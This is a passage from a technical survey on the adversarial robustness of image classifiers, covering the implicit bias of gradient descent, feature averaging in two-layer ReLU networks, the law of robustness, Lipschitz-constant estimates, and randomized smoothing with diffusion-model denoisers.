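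Take a task with two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, and a network with a single output f(x) whose sign gives the predicted class. The theorem covers the exponential loss, which adds up exp(−y f(x)) over the training points, and the logistic and cross-entropy losses, which behave in the same way when scores are large. For ReLU networks it describes gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough that every training point must be on the correct side, the loss goes to zero and the weight vector θ grows without limit. Its direction approaches that of a stationary point of this problem:

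minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

This happens because a point with a score of 5 contributes about 150 times as much to the exponential loss as a point with a score of 10. As scores grow, training therefore works almost entirely on the points with the smallest scores. Lyu and Li prove that a smoothed version of the smallest score, divided by ‖θ‖^q, never decreases from then on.

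Stationarity is a weaker condition than optimality. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, compares the result to proving that an ordinary minimization reaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not even be a local minimum.

### Larger scores at the same radius

Doubling every weight in a two-layer network makes every score four times as large but, like any rescaling of the scores, leaves the certified radius unchanged. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) points out that the robustness of a homogeneous network depends only on the direction of its weight vector. A network can thus train for a very long time, with rising scores and falling loss, and gain no robustness if that direction stays the same.

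The implicit bias does give a certificate, though. A two-layer ReLU network without biases computes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, w_j·x).

Neuron j can change the output by at most |v_j|‖w_j‖ per unit of change in the input, so L is at most the sum of these products. A product ab is never more than (a² + b²)/2, which gives

L ≤ ½ Σ_j (v_j² + ‖w_j‖²) = ‖θ‖²/2.

With a single output, the prediction changes only if f reaches zero, so the certified radius is |f(x)|/L, without the factor of √2 needed when several scores compete. At a training point where the score has size at least 1, the radius is therefore at least 2/‖θ‖². Minimizing the weight norm maximizes this guarantee, so gradient flow pushes towards a better certificate even though the loss has no term for it.

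The practical benefit is a separate question. Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, with no biases after the first layer, for 10,000 epochs. They raised the learning rate as the loss fell, and the loss reached about 10⁻⁸⁸². Between epoch 38 and the end, the normalized margin (the smallest gap between scores, divided by the product of the layers' weight norms) grew 21-fold, from 0.0000565 to 0.00118. They measured ℓ2 robustness with a standard attack by Carlini and Wagner. The final network was clearly more robust than the one from epoch 38 on both training and test images, except at small radii on the test set.

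From epoch 935 onward, however, the margin grew another 2.6-fold while robustness at some radii improved little or not at all. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's local Lipschitz constant was also changing. The certified radius was also tiny. Even in a fully connected network, where the weight norms give a better bound than in a convolutional one, a normalized margin of 0.00118 certifies an ℓ2 radius of less than 0.001. The attack results differed between the networks at radii around 0.3, hundreds of times larger.

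### Two networks for the same clusters

That gap might only mean that the bound is loose. But a small example shows that a network with a smaller weight norm can be less robust than one with a larger norm, which is a deeper problem.

Suppose the data form k tight clusters, half in each class. Their centers μ_1, …, μ_k are orthogonal and have length √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. Any two centers are √(2d) apart, so no classifier can protect all of them against changes longer than half that distance, √(d/2).

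One way to classify these data uses only two neurons. Let s₊ be the sum of the positive centers and s₋ the sum of the negative ones, and let

f(x) = max(0, s₊·x)/d − max(0, s₋·x)/d.

At a positive center the first term is 1 and the second is 0, and at a negative center these values are swapped, so the score is 1 at every positive center and −1 at every negative one. Moving a positive center a distance r in the direction of s₋ − s₊ lowers the first term by (r/2)√(k/d) and raises the second by the same amount, so the score reaches zero at r = √(d/k). No shorter move can bring it to zero, because f never changes faster than √(k/d) per unit of distance. For each neuron, the product |v|‖w‖ is √(k/(2d)). The weight norm is therefore smallest when |v| = ‖w‖, which makes ‖θ‖² equal to 4√(k/(2d)). The radius certified by the weight norm, 2/‖θ‖², is then √(d/(2k)).

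The alternative is one neuron per cluster, with a threshold:

f(x) = Σ_j y_j max(0, 2μ_j·x/d − 1).

At the center μ_j, neuron j outputs 1, and every other neuron has an input of −1 and is off. A change shorter than √d/2 moves each neuron's input by less than 1, so neuron j stays on, the others stay off, and the prediction stays the same. With 100 clusters, the averaging network fails at a change of length √d/10, while the thresholded network keeps its prediction for changes up to √d/2, five times as long.

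With d = 3,072, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, and k = 100, the two networks compare as follows.

| | Averaging network | One thresholded neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight norm, biases included | 0.51 | 200 |
| Distance over which the prediction holds | 5.5 | 27.7 |
| Radius certified from the weight norm | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| Radius certified from the exact global L | 5.5 | 2.8 |

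Averaging keeps the weights small because the squared lengths of orthogonal vectors add, by Pythagoras's theorem. A neuron that responds to 50 clusters needs a weight vector only √50, or about seven, times as long as that of a neuron that responds to one. If each cluster has its own neuron, the fifty weight vectors have a total length fifty times that of one. The biases that set the thresholds also count towards ‖θ‖. An optimizer that favors small weight norms will therefore favor averaging, although the network with separate neurons is five times as robust.

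The last row of the table shows that even the exact Lipschitz constant ranks the two networks in the wrong order, because the thresholded network is steepest at remote inputs where all 100 neurons are on. A certification proof restricted to the neighborhood of each center, where one neuron is on, would recover the full 27.7.

### Proofs that averaging is what training finds

The example shows that a fragile network has a smaller norm than a particular robust one. Vardi and colleagues proved the much stronger result that every stationary point of the margin problem is fragile on data of this kind. Their result covers two-layer networks of any width. The training points have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and their number m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them. For exactly orthogonal points with 3,072 coordinates, that allows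 1,024 points. For any such stationary point, adding or subtracting a single vector z, depending on the class, flips the prediction at every training point. If the classes are balanced up to a constant factor, the length of z is at most of order √(d/m). They also show that a thresholded network like the one above withstands changes of order √d on the same data.

The argument rests on what stationarity implies about the weights. The weight vector of each hidden neuron must equal

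w_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i,

where the sum runs over the training points that switch the neuron on and no λ_i is negative. Each neuron is thus a weighted sum of training points, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. Now let z be a small multiple of Σ_i y_i x_i. Because the points are nearly orthogonal, y_i x_i·z is positive for every i. Subtracting z from an input therefore lowers the input of every neuron with a positive output weight and raises that of every neuron with a negative one. All the neurons err in the same direction, and their errors add up. Since z depends only on the data, the same change fools every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach. This matches two things that researchers had seen in practice: some perturbations work on most images, and many transfer from one model to another.

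The theorem covers only the training points themselves, and it requires fewer of them than there are input coordinates. In experiments, though, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation flipped almost all examples in much larger datasets. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits for data in k clusters with Gaussian noise. Given somewhat more than k training points, every stationary network classifies new points accurately, yet a change much shorter than √d flips its predictions on them. Making the network wider doesn't help, even though a wide network could represent the robust solution.

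The theorem's condition on the clusters is severe. With exactly orthogonal centers and 3,072 coordinates, it allows nine clusters if the noise around each center has a typical length of 1, and none if the noise is as long as the centers. The constants in such proofs are usually stricter than necessary, so the effect probably also occurs in some cases the theorem doesn't cover. But real photographs are nowhere near meeting the theorem's condition.

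Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, dropped the assumption of infinite training time. They followed gradient descent step by step on orthogonal clusters, with fixed output weights and very small initial weights. After on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, every positive neuron's weight vector is close to a multiple of s₊, and every negative neuron's is close to a multiple of s₋. Accuracy is then almost perfect on clean data and almost zero under changes of order √(d/k). The proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which suggests billions of coordinates for ten clusters, but their simulation with ten clusters and 3,072 coordinates showed the same averaging.

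All of these results describe networks that are less robust than the data allow. In the worked example, the fragile network still withstands a change of length 5.5, about 40 times the benchmark radius of 36/255. So averaging alone can't explain why the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined changed its prediction within a distance of 0.07. Something about real images or deeper networks must account for most of that fragility.

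### Finer labels and a different activation

Averaging merges clusters that share a label, so one remedy is to give them different labels. Li and colleagues proved that if a network is trained to predict the cluster, and the clusters are combined into two classes only afterwards, gradient descent finds one direction per cluster and the resulting network withstands input changes of order √d. Li and colleagues also construct a fragile network that predicts every cluster correctly, so the labels alone don't guarantee robustness, and the implicit bias of gradient descent favors it here.

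They tested the idea by training ResNet18 classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, once with all ten classes and once with the classes merged into two. On the two-class task, the networks trained on ten classes were more accurate under ℓ2 PGD attacks. A developer whose product needs fine labels anyway gets this gain from ordinary training. The gain is limited, however, since standard CIFAR-10 classifiers already learn from all ten labels and remain easy to attack. A class such as "dog" presumably contains many unlabeled clusters.

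In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) changed the activation function instead. Their polynomial ReLU raises a neuron's response to a power p and divides the result by ‖w‖^(p−1). For an input of length 1, this multiplies the usual ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron's weight vector. With p = 3, a neuron whose cosine with the input is 0.1 gives a hundredth of its usual response.

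Early in training, while the network's weights are tiny, each neuron turns towards a weighted sum of the training points that activate it. The standard ReLU gives these points equal weight, so the neuron drifts to the class average. When p is 3 or more, the points closest to the neuron in angle get the most weight, and it tends to settle on a single cluster.

The activation also weakens the attack. Suppose the centers have length 1 and an attacker spreads a change of length b evenly over m clusters of the opposite class. The matching neurons together produce m(b/√m)^p = m^(1−p/2) b^p. With p = 1 this total grows with √m, which is why averaging and even unthresholded single-cluster neurons are fragile. With p = 2 spreading the change doesn't affect the total, and with p = 3 it shrinks it. Min and Vidal show that for such centers the critical radius rises from 1/√k for the averaging classifier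 to √2/2 for the polynomial one. In the units of the worked example, these are √(d/k) and √(d/2).

Min and Vidal conjectured in 2024 that training finds the robust classifier. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved this for p > 2, and also that no classifier for these data can withstand a change larger than √2/2. This is the clearest positive answer from theory, because training on clean data, with no adversarial examples and no penalty, reaches essentially the best possible radius.

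The conditions are narrow. The clusters must be orthogonal and tight, the loss must be squared error, and the initial weights must be tiny. Each cluster also needs at least one neuron that starts out clearly closer to it than to any other cluster of its class. Ordinary random initialization doesn't satisfy this last condition, but it still led to the robust classifier in the paper's experiments.

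Min and Vidal describe their method as standard training without a defense. Under a strict definition of ordinary training, it is a targeted defense because they chose the activation to make the network robust, though it adds unusually little computation. When they trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to tell even from odd MNIST digits, those with larger p were more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on clean images. But the neurons had not learned individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gain.

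### Training time, depth and other optimizers

Even where gradient descent is biased towards the most robust solution, it may take too long to get there. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied one of the smallest possible cases, a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1. The best decision threshold is 0, which is a distance of 1 from each point. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost every starting point the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps.

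The threshold is (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). During training, the numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows like ln(t). Under a common initialization with zero biases, the threshold starts at exactly 0, moves away during training, and then slowly returns toward 0. Of 10,000 simulated runs, 2,368 fitted the data, and in more than a tenth of these the numerator converged to 1 or above. Getting within 0.01 of the best threshold then requires a denominator of about 100, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps at the learning rate of 0.05 used in the simulations.

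Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitive, which is true for reaching the optimum, but the practical loss in their example is modest. With a numerator of 1, the threshold after a million steps would be about 0.08 from its best position, a loss of 8% of the radius. Averaging 100 clusters reduces the radius by 80% early in training. Slow convergence could reduce it more in a larger network that starts far from its best direction, as they expect, but they prove the rate only for this network. For linear models, variants of gradient descent that enlarge their steps as the loss falls converge much faster. Lyu and Li prove that the bias towards stationary points of the margin problem persists with such growing steps in smooth homogeneous networks, which exclude ReLU networks. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that very large steps in ReLU networks can overshoot and switch neurons off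 permanently.

There is little evidence on how depth affects robustness. In one 2025 experiment by Min and Vidal, with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a four-layer ReLU network was about as fragile as a two-layer one, and switching to the tanh activation didn't help either. The proofs of fragility all concern two-layer networks.

The margin theorem now covers more networks and optimizers. In 2022 Vardi listed non-homogeneous networks, such as those with residual connections, as an open problem. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result to a class of them. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends it to two widely used optimizers, with the margin defined by non-Euclidean norms, but its smoothness condition excludes ReLU networks.

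These extensions bring the theory closer to the models people train in practice, but they concern the margin relative to the size of the weights, which in the cluster example is larger for the fragile network. A proof that a deep network becomes robust would have to bound the distance from its inputs to the decision boundary, and so far the positive results of that kind depend on clusters as tidy as the ones above.

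## Larger networks and general-purpose regularizers

Developers make networks larger mainly to gain accuracy. If size also moved decision boundaries away from the data, larger networks would be more robust without targeted defenses. The best-known theorem on the subject proves that small networks cannot fit noisy data smoothly, but it leaves open whether large ones do.

### The law of robustness

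Suppose that a model f with p adjustable parameters must fit n training points with d coordinates each, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and are noisy, so even the best possible predictor has a mean squared error of σ². Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if f fits the training data more closely than the noise allows, with a training error of σ² − ε or less, then with high probability

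L ≥ (ε/σ) √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. A model with as many parameters as training points therefore has a Lipschitz constant of order √d, or about 55 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. Bringing L down to order 1 takes about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting the points requires.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional data such as Gaussian vectors or points drawn uniformly from a sphere. Under isoperimetry, a function f with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value at almost every input. The probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant that depends on the data distribution.

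When the labels are random choices of 1 and −1, a single function fixed before the data is drawn is unlikely to fit them. The function can't be near 1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so it takes at least one of the two values with a probability of only about exp(−d/L²). To fit the data, it must take that rare value at a constant fraction of the n points, which happens with a probability of about exp(−nd/L²). The probability that some function in a family of N fits is at most N times as large, so a fit is likely only if log N is at least about nd/L². Rounding p bounded parameters to a fine grid gives a family with log N of about p, and rearranging gives the law.

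Nothing in this argument involves training. Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit to exist, but their example is a long way from a useful classifier. It puts a bump at every training point:

f(x) = Σ_i y_i g(‖x − x_i‖),

where g falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. Random points on a sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so the bumps don't disturb one another's centers. This function needs n(d + 1) parameters because it stores the whole training set. A new random point is also more than 1 away from all the others, so its score is zero. The model has good certificates on its training data and no predictions anywhere else. A large network still has to find a fit that is smooth and also generalizes, and in two-layer ReLU networks gradient descent can prefer a fragile fit to a robust one.

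The law applies only to models that fit their training data to below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer could avoid it by stopping training at that level, which is a reason to avoid very long training on noisy labels. Distilling a large network into a small one does not avoid the law, because it improves the trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the large network's size.

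### How many parameters real images call for

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 coordinates each, so nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant dimension to be much lower than 784, because handwritten digits vary in far fewer independent ways than their pixels could. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly one to ten million parameters. They compare this with an experiment by Madry and colleagues, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. Madry and colleagues used adversarial training, so the comparison is about how large a defended network needs to be.

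For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks trained for robustness by 2021 had between 100 million and one billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that there may have been no robust ImageNet models simply because networks were too small. They call the comparison highly speculative, and it depends heavily on the effective dimension. They cite one estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters, a size some of those networks already had. They also warn that tightly packed data behave as if they had more dimensions, so 40 may be too low.

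*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) restates the law for classifiers in terms of class stability, the mean distance from an input to the decision boundary, because L depends on the scale of the scores. It proves that, for a two-class task with noisy labels, any classifier fitting below the noise level has a class stability of at most order √(p/(nd)), in units of the typical input length. The result covers discontinuous classifiers and, with some extra assumptions, those whose scores come from a Lipschitz function.

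This version of the law can be compared with the benchmark radii. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical image lies about 0.25 × √3,072, or 13.9, from the average image. Without the theorem's constants, the law caps the mean distance to the boundary at 13.9 × √(p/(3,072n)), which is 0.25√(p/n). With a million parameters and 50,000 images, the cap is about 1.1, roughly eight times the benchmark radius of 36/255. The omitted constants would probably raise the cap, and so would a lower effective dimension. A shortage of parameters therefore can't explain why the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined changed its prediction within a distance of 0.07.

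Network size could matter at larger radii. An ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates, so an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of about 6.1 to cover every ℓ∞ change of 4/255. By the same rough calculation, a network trained on the usual set of about 1.2 million ImageNet images would need about 700 million parameters at that radius.

Even this depends on whether real images satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped that assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* and found that a number of parameters proportional to n, rather than nd, may be enough for a smooth fit. For arbitrary bounded data, their lower bound on L is of order n^(1/d). With n = 50,000 points and d = 3,072 coordinates, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound hardly constrains L.

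von Berg and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and class stability rose with width, along with test accuracy. This is encouraging, but a mean distance can be large while many inputs lie close to the boundary, and certified accuracy depends on how many inputs clear a given radius.

### Smooth on the training data, fragile on new data

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalization, meaning whether a model that is robust on its training points is also robust on new ones. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared error. If the training error is R, an attacker who can move each training input by up to ρ can raise it to at most (√R + Lρ)², because the output moves by at most Lρ. On new data, the error is at least σ² even without an attack. A smooth model that has fitted the noise in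 its training data therefore looks more robust on that data than it is. For example, with σ² = 0.09, R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.04 on the training set and at least 0.09 on new inputs.

More and colleagues then ask how large L must be for such a gap to occur. Over the whole family of Lipschitz functions, L must again be of order n^(1/d). Among functions with low error under attack, the bound also depends on the radius ρ. This bound is almost certainly trivial for inputs with thousands of coordinates, since it requires n^(−1/d) to be small, and for CIFAR-10 n^(−1/d) is 0.996. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, which More and colleagues note enters only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry. The work has no experiments. Its practical lesson is that wide margins on the training set are poor evidence of wide margins in use, at least when labels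 are noisy.

### Slopes measured in wider networks

Khromov and Singh's measurements bear on whether training finds smoother functions in larger networks. They trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, without explicit regularization, until the networks had nearly converged. For six of these networks, they report the steepest gradient at any training image, which is a lower bound on L. They also ran PGD for 1,000 steps within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and measured the average slope between each image and its attacked copy. The last column below gives the margin an image would need for a certificate at 36/255 if L were as small as the steepest gradient, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1.

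| Width | Parameters | Steepest gradient at a training image | Steepest average slope to an attacked copy | Margin needed at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 148 | 118 | 30 |
| 7 | 19,000 | 634 | 507 | 127 |
| 10 | 39,000 | 756 | 601 | 151 |
| 20 | 153,000 | 172 | 141 | 34 |
| 30 | 343,000 | 124 | 103 | 25 |
| 40 | 609,000 | 106 | 87 | 21 |

The slope rises until the network is just large enough to fit its training set, at about 50,000 parameters, and then falls. Test loss follows the same pattern, known as double descent. A network at the threshold can barely fit every point, so its function must bend sharply to do so, while a larger network can fit the points more smoothly. Khromov and Singh also found this pattern in fully connected networks and vision transformers.

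The steepest gradient falls sevenfold from its peak, but measuring from the peak overstates the improvement. The widest network in the table has about 60 times as many parameters as the narrowest, and its steepest gradient is only 28% lower. At the rate of decline between widths 20 and 40, a further tenfold reduction would require roughly 700 times as many parameters, and the decline was slowing. This extrapolation is very rough because the figures come from one random seed. A margin of 21 would also be extreme, since it makes the winning class about a billion times as probable as the runner-up.

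In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) found the same rise and fall in convolutional networks, ResNet18s and vision transformers trained without batch normalization or weight decay. Their main measure, the root mean square of the slopes at the training points, is an average and can miss a few very steep places. But for the convolutional networks and ResNets, the product of the layers' spectral norms, a valid upper bound on L, also peaked near the threshold and then fell. The pattern also held on test images and on random noise far from the data.

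Khromov and Singh saw the upper bound start to rise again in the widest of their fully connected networks, which had up to 131,072 neurons and were trained on a small synthetic dataset called MNIST1D. The true constant lies between the upper and lower bounds, so its behavior in very wide networks is uncertain.

Large models seem to tolerate long training better than models near the threshold. Gamba and colleagues found that the average slope of threshold-sized networks kept rising throughout training, whereas large networks fitted the data quickly and their slopes then grew only slowly. Khromov and Singh measured this late growth more precisely, finding that doubling the length of training raised the lower bound by about 38% in a fully connected network with 256 hidden neurons and by about 22% in a convolutional one. Slow growth is compatible with delayed robustness if margins grow faster,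 but the growth in slopes itself works against robustness.

Developers who scale up a model rarely change only its width. On MNIST1D, going from two hidden layers to five multiplied the lower bound by about six. Going from 100 training examples to 4,000 multiplied it by about four, presumably because the function had to pass through more points. Increasing depth and data can therefore cancel some or all of the gain from width.

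### Large pretrained classifiers under attack

Widely used image classifiers are far larger than the networks in the table and are not smooth enough to withstand small attacks. Khromov and Singh computed the gradients of a pretrained ResNet18 at all of the roughly 1.2 million ImageNet training images. The largest gradient norm was about 279. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on the scale of the network's inputs, a certificate based on that norm would require a margin of 197, while the ResNet-56 in the earlier CIFAR-10 example had a margin of 10.2.

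Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, attacked standard pretrained models, including a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. They found adversarial examples for ViT-B/16 within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over the image alters each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level. The result rules out a general guarantee for ViT-B/16 even at that distance, though it doesn't show what share of images an attacker could break.

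Their work on CIFAR-10 better indicates how many images have a usable margin. They leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that refuses inputs with small margins. An adversarial example within distance ε of the original image can't be far beyond the decision boundary, so its margin is at most a constant times Lε, and the detector uses a threshold of this form. With a valid Lipschitz bound L, a clean image that passes would have a certified radius of at least ε, so the share of clean images that pass roughly estimates the share that a Lipschitz certificate could cover.

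On an ordinary VGG16, a standard convolutional network, one version of the detector rejected 93.6% of clean images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. After adversarial training of the same architecture, it rejected 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of the attacks. By this measure, about 6% of images are far enough from a decision boundary in the ordinary network, compared with about 68% in the adversarially trained one. These are not certified accuracies, because the detector estimates L locally and the estimate may be too low. But errors in the estimate probably don't explain such a large gap.

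### Weight decay, flat minima and augmentation

General-purpose regularizers might close some of this gap. Weight decay has the most evidence. Khromov and Singh trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with eight settings of weight decay, from none to 0.0025, and found that the steepest gradient fell as weight decay increased, with some noise. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had a similar effect. Khromov and Singh did not attack or certify these networks, and smaller gradients don't make a network more robust if its margins shrink by the same factor. Networks trained with weight decay were not very robust when Tsuzuku and colleagues attacked one at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and Walker and colleagues attacked another at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

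Sharpness-aware minimization and large learning rates instead favor flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Sharpness-aware minimization does this directly, by reducing the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights. A large learning rate does it as a side effect, since gradient descent with step size η is stable only where the curvature of the loss is below 2/η.

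There is a reason to expect flat minima to help with robustness. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so a small change to W and a small change to x affect the network through the same product. Let u be the gradient of the loss with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to W then has size ‖u‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x has size at most ‖W‖‖u‖. It follows that

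‖gradient in x‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) × ‖gradient in W‖.

So a network that is insensitive to its first-layer weights is also insensitive to its inputs, if ‖W‖ is not large. Gamba and colleagues extend this to curvature. For squared error near a minimum, they bound the mean squared input gradient of the loss by a multiple of the total curvature times the largest training loss. In their experiments, curvature and input gradients both peaked at the threshold size and fell in larger networks.

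That bound approaches zero as the training loss does, however close the decision boundary is, so a small bound doesn't guarantee robustness. A tiny loss gradient also causes gradient masking, so a flat network could do well against a weak version of PGD without being robust. Testing whether flatness helps would require attacks that don't rely on the loss gradient, such as Square Attack. The bound also covers only the training points and gives no certified radius. Khromov and Singh leave the effect of large learning rates on L to future work.

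Ordinary data augmentation trains the network on shifted, cropped or flipped copies of its images. These changes are much larger than an adversarial change, but they occur in a few natural directions, while an attacker searches thousands of directions for the worst one. The ResNet50 that Khromov and Singh trained on ImageNet used random crops, weight decay of 0.0001, batch normalization and an initial learning rate of 0.1, a setup close to what many practitioners use. Between epochs 60 and 90, its steepest gradient still grew by about a fifth and the product bound by a factor of about 20. The combination did not stop the growth, though the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one part.

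### Tighter estimates of the slope

The product bound fails for networks like this ResNet50 whether or not they are robust, so a better method might certify some ordinary networks. Khromov and Singh built a network small enough to check, with two hidden layers and two input coordinates. The steepest gradient was 136 at the training points and 144 in a dense search of the whole input square, while the product bound was 389. The gradient was steepest near the decision boundary. A better estimator could tighten the bound for that network by a factor of at most 2.7, but the possible improvement increases rapidly with depth.

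Some of the slack comes from needlessly large constants. Luo and colleagues correct the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid activation to 1/4 and that of softmax to 1/2, where earlier papers had given 1 for both. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, the sigmoid correction tightens the product bound by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. It doesn't help ReLU networks, because the constant for ReLU is 1.

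A more general method, LipSDP, treats the layers together. For any two inputs, the change in a ReLU neuron's output is between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. LipSDP collects these constraints for all neurons into one large matrix inequality and searches for the smallest L consistent with them. The bound is much tighter than the product of the layers' norms, but the computation becomes impractical for deep networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits the problem into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth.

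They also restrict the bound to a ball around a chosen input. Inside a small ball, many ReLU neurons never switch on or off. A neuron that stays on has a slope of 1 and one that stays off has a slope of 0, so only the remaining neurons need the full range from 0 to 1. The program computes these ranges one layer at a time, using each layer's result to compute the next. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the size of the gradient at its center, the smallest value any valid bound could have.

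A local bound holds only inside its ball, so a ball that is too small limits the certified radius. If the local constant in a ball of radius s is L(s), the certified radius is the smaller of s and M/(√2 L(s)). Suppose the margin M is 10, and L(s) is 50 for s = 0.1 and 100 for s = 0.2. The smaller ball certifies a radius of 0.1, which is the size of the ball itself. The larger ball certifies only 0.07 because its local constant is higher. The best s lies between these two values. A local bound improves most on a global one when the steepest slopes occur far from the data, as in the thresholded two-layer network for clusters.

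Gains like this are most plausible in small, fully connected networks, for which Xu and Sivaranjani designed their method. The certificates that Tsuzuku and colleagues computed for their small network were loose enough that a better proof could improve them considerably. For standard pretrained classifiers, Zhang and colleagues still call numerical Lipschitz bounds vacuous. Replacing the bound with a slope sampled near the input avoids this problem but no longer proves that the prediction is stable, because the slope may be steeper between samples. If an attack succeeds at a distance of 0.07 or 0.1, no estimator can certify a larger radius.

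## Off-the-shelf classifiers certified by randomized smoothing

A successful attack on a classifier limits how robust that classifier can be certified to be, but the limit doesn't apply to a system built around it. Randomized smoothing certifies the majority vote of the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input, and this vote can be stable even where a single prediction is not. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used this method to obtain strong certificates from two public models that had not been trained for security. They placed a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and retrained neither. The combination reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

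### Ordinary classifiers under noise

Smoothing needs a classifier that recognizes most noisy copies of an image, which classifiers trained on clean images usually can't do. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that the smoothed classifier was right on only 12% of clean images. Its certified accuracy was 4% at a radius of 0.5 and zero at a radius of 1.

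They then trained a separate network to remove the noise before classification and left the classifier unchanged. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 33%, or to 31% when they treated the classifier as a black box and trained the denoiser using substitute classifiers. The black-box version also let them apply the method to commercial image-recognition services from Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai.

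Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) reported similar results in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, using heavier noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per coordinate. At radius 0.5, smoothing an ordinarily trained network gave a certified accuracy of 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet, compared with 41.4% and 45.4% for networks trained on noisy images.

Lin and colleagues also propose a faster method that uses no denoiser or training on noise, and report 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. This result doesn't show that ordinary training is enough, because the method doesn't produce a valid certificate. A smoothing certificate requires a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote when the network classifies noisy copies of an image. The method never runs the network on noisy copies, but approximates it by a linear function around the clean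 image and computes the effect of noise on that function, which doesn't supply the bound. They justify the approximation for small noise, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 27.7. When an ordinarily trained network actually classified noisy copies, the vote was right for only 8.4% of clean images.

### From noisy copies to a radius

Diffusion models can supply the missing skill because they learn to recover training images from copies with added Gaussian noise of many different strengths. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, numbered by a timestep t. Carlini and colleagues use only one of these steps, in the following procedure.

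1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the image.
2. Find the timestep at which the diffusion model expects this much noise. Its training images have the form √α_t × image + √(1 − α_t) × noise, where α_t falls as t rises, so the right timestep is the one with σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t, to match the scale of the training images, and run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
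4. Classify the estimate with the ordinary classifier.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, typically 10,000 or 100,000 times, and count the votes.
6. Compute from the count a lower bound pA on the winning class's true share of the vote.
7. Report the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the smoothing formula with all the remaining votes assigned to a single rival.

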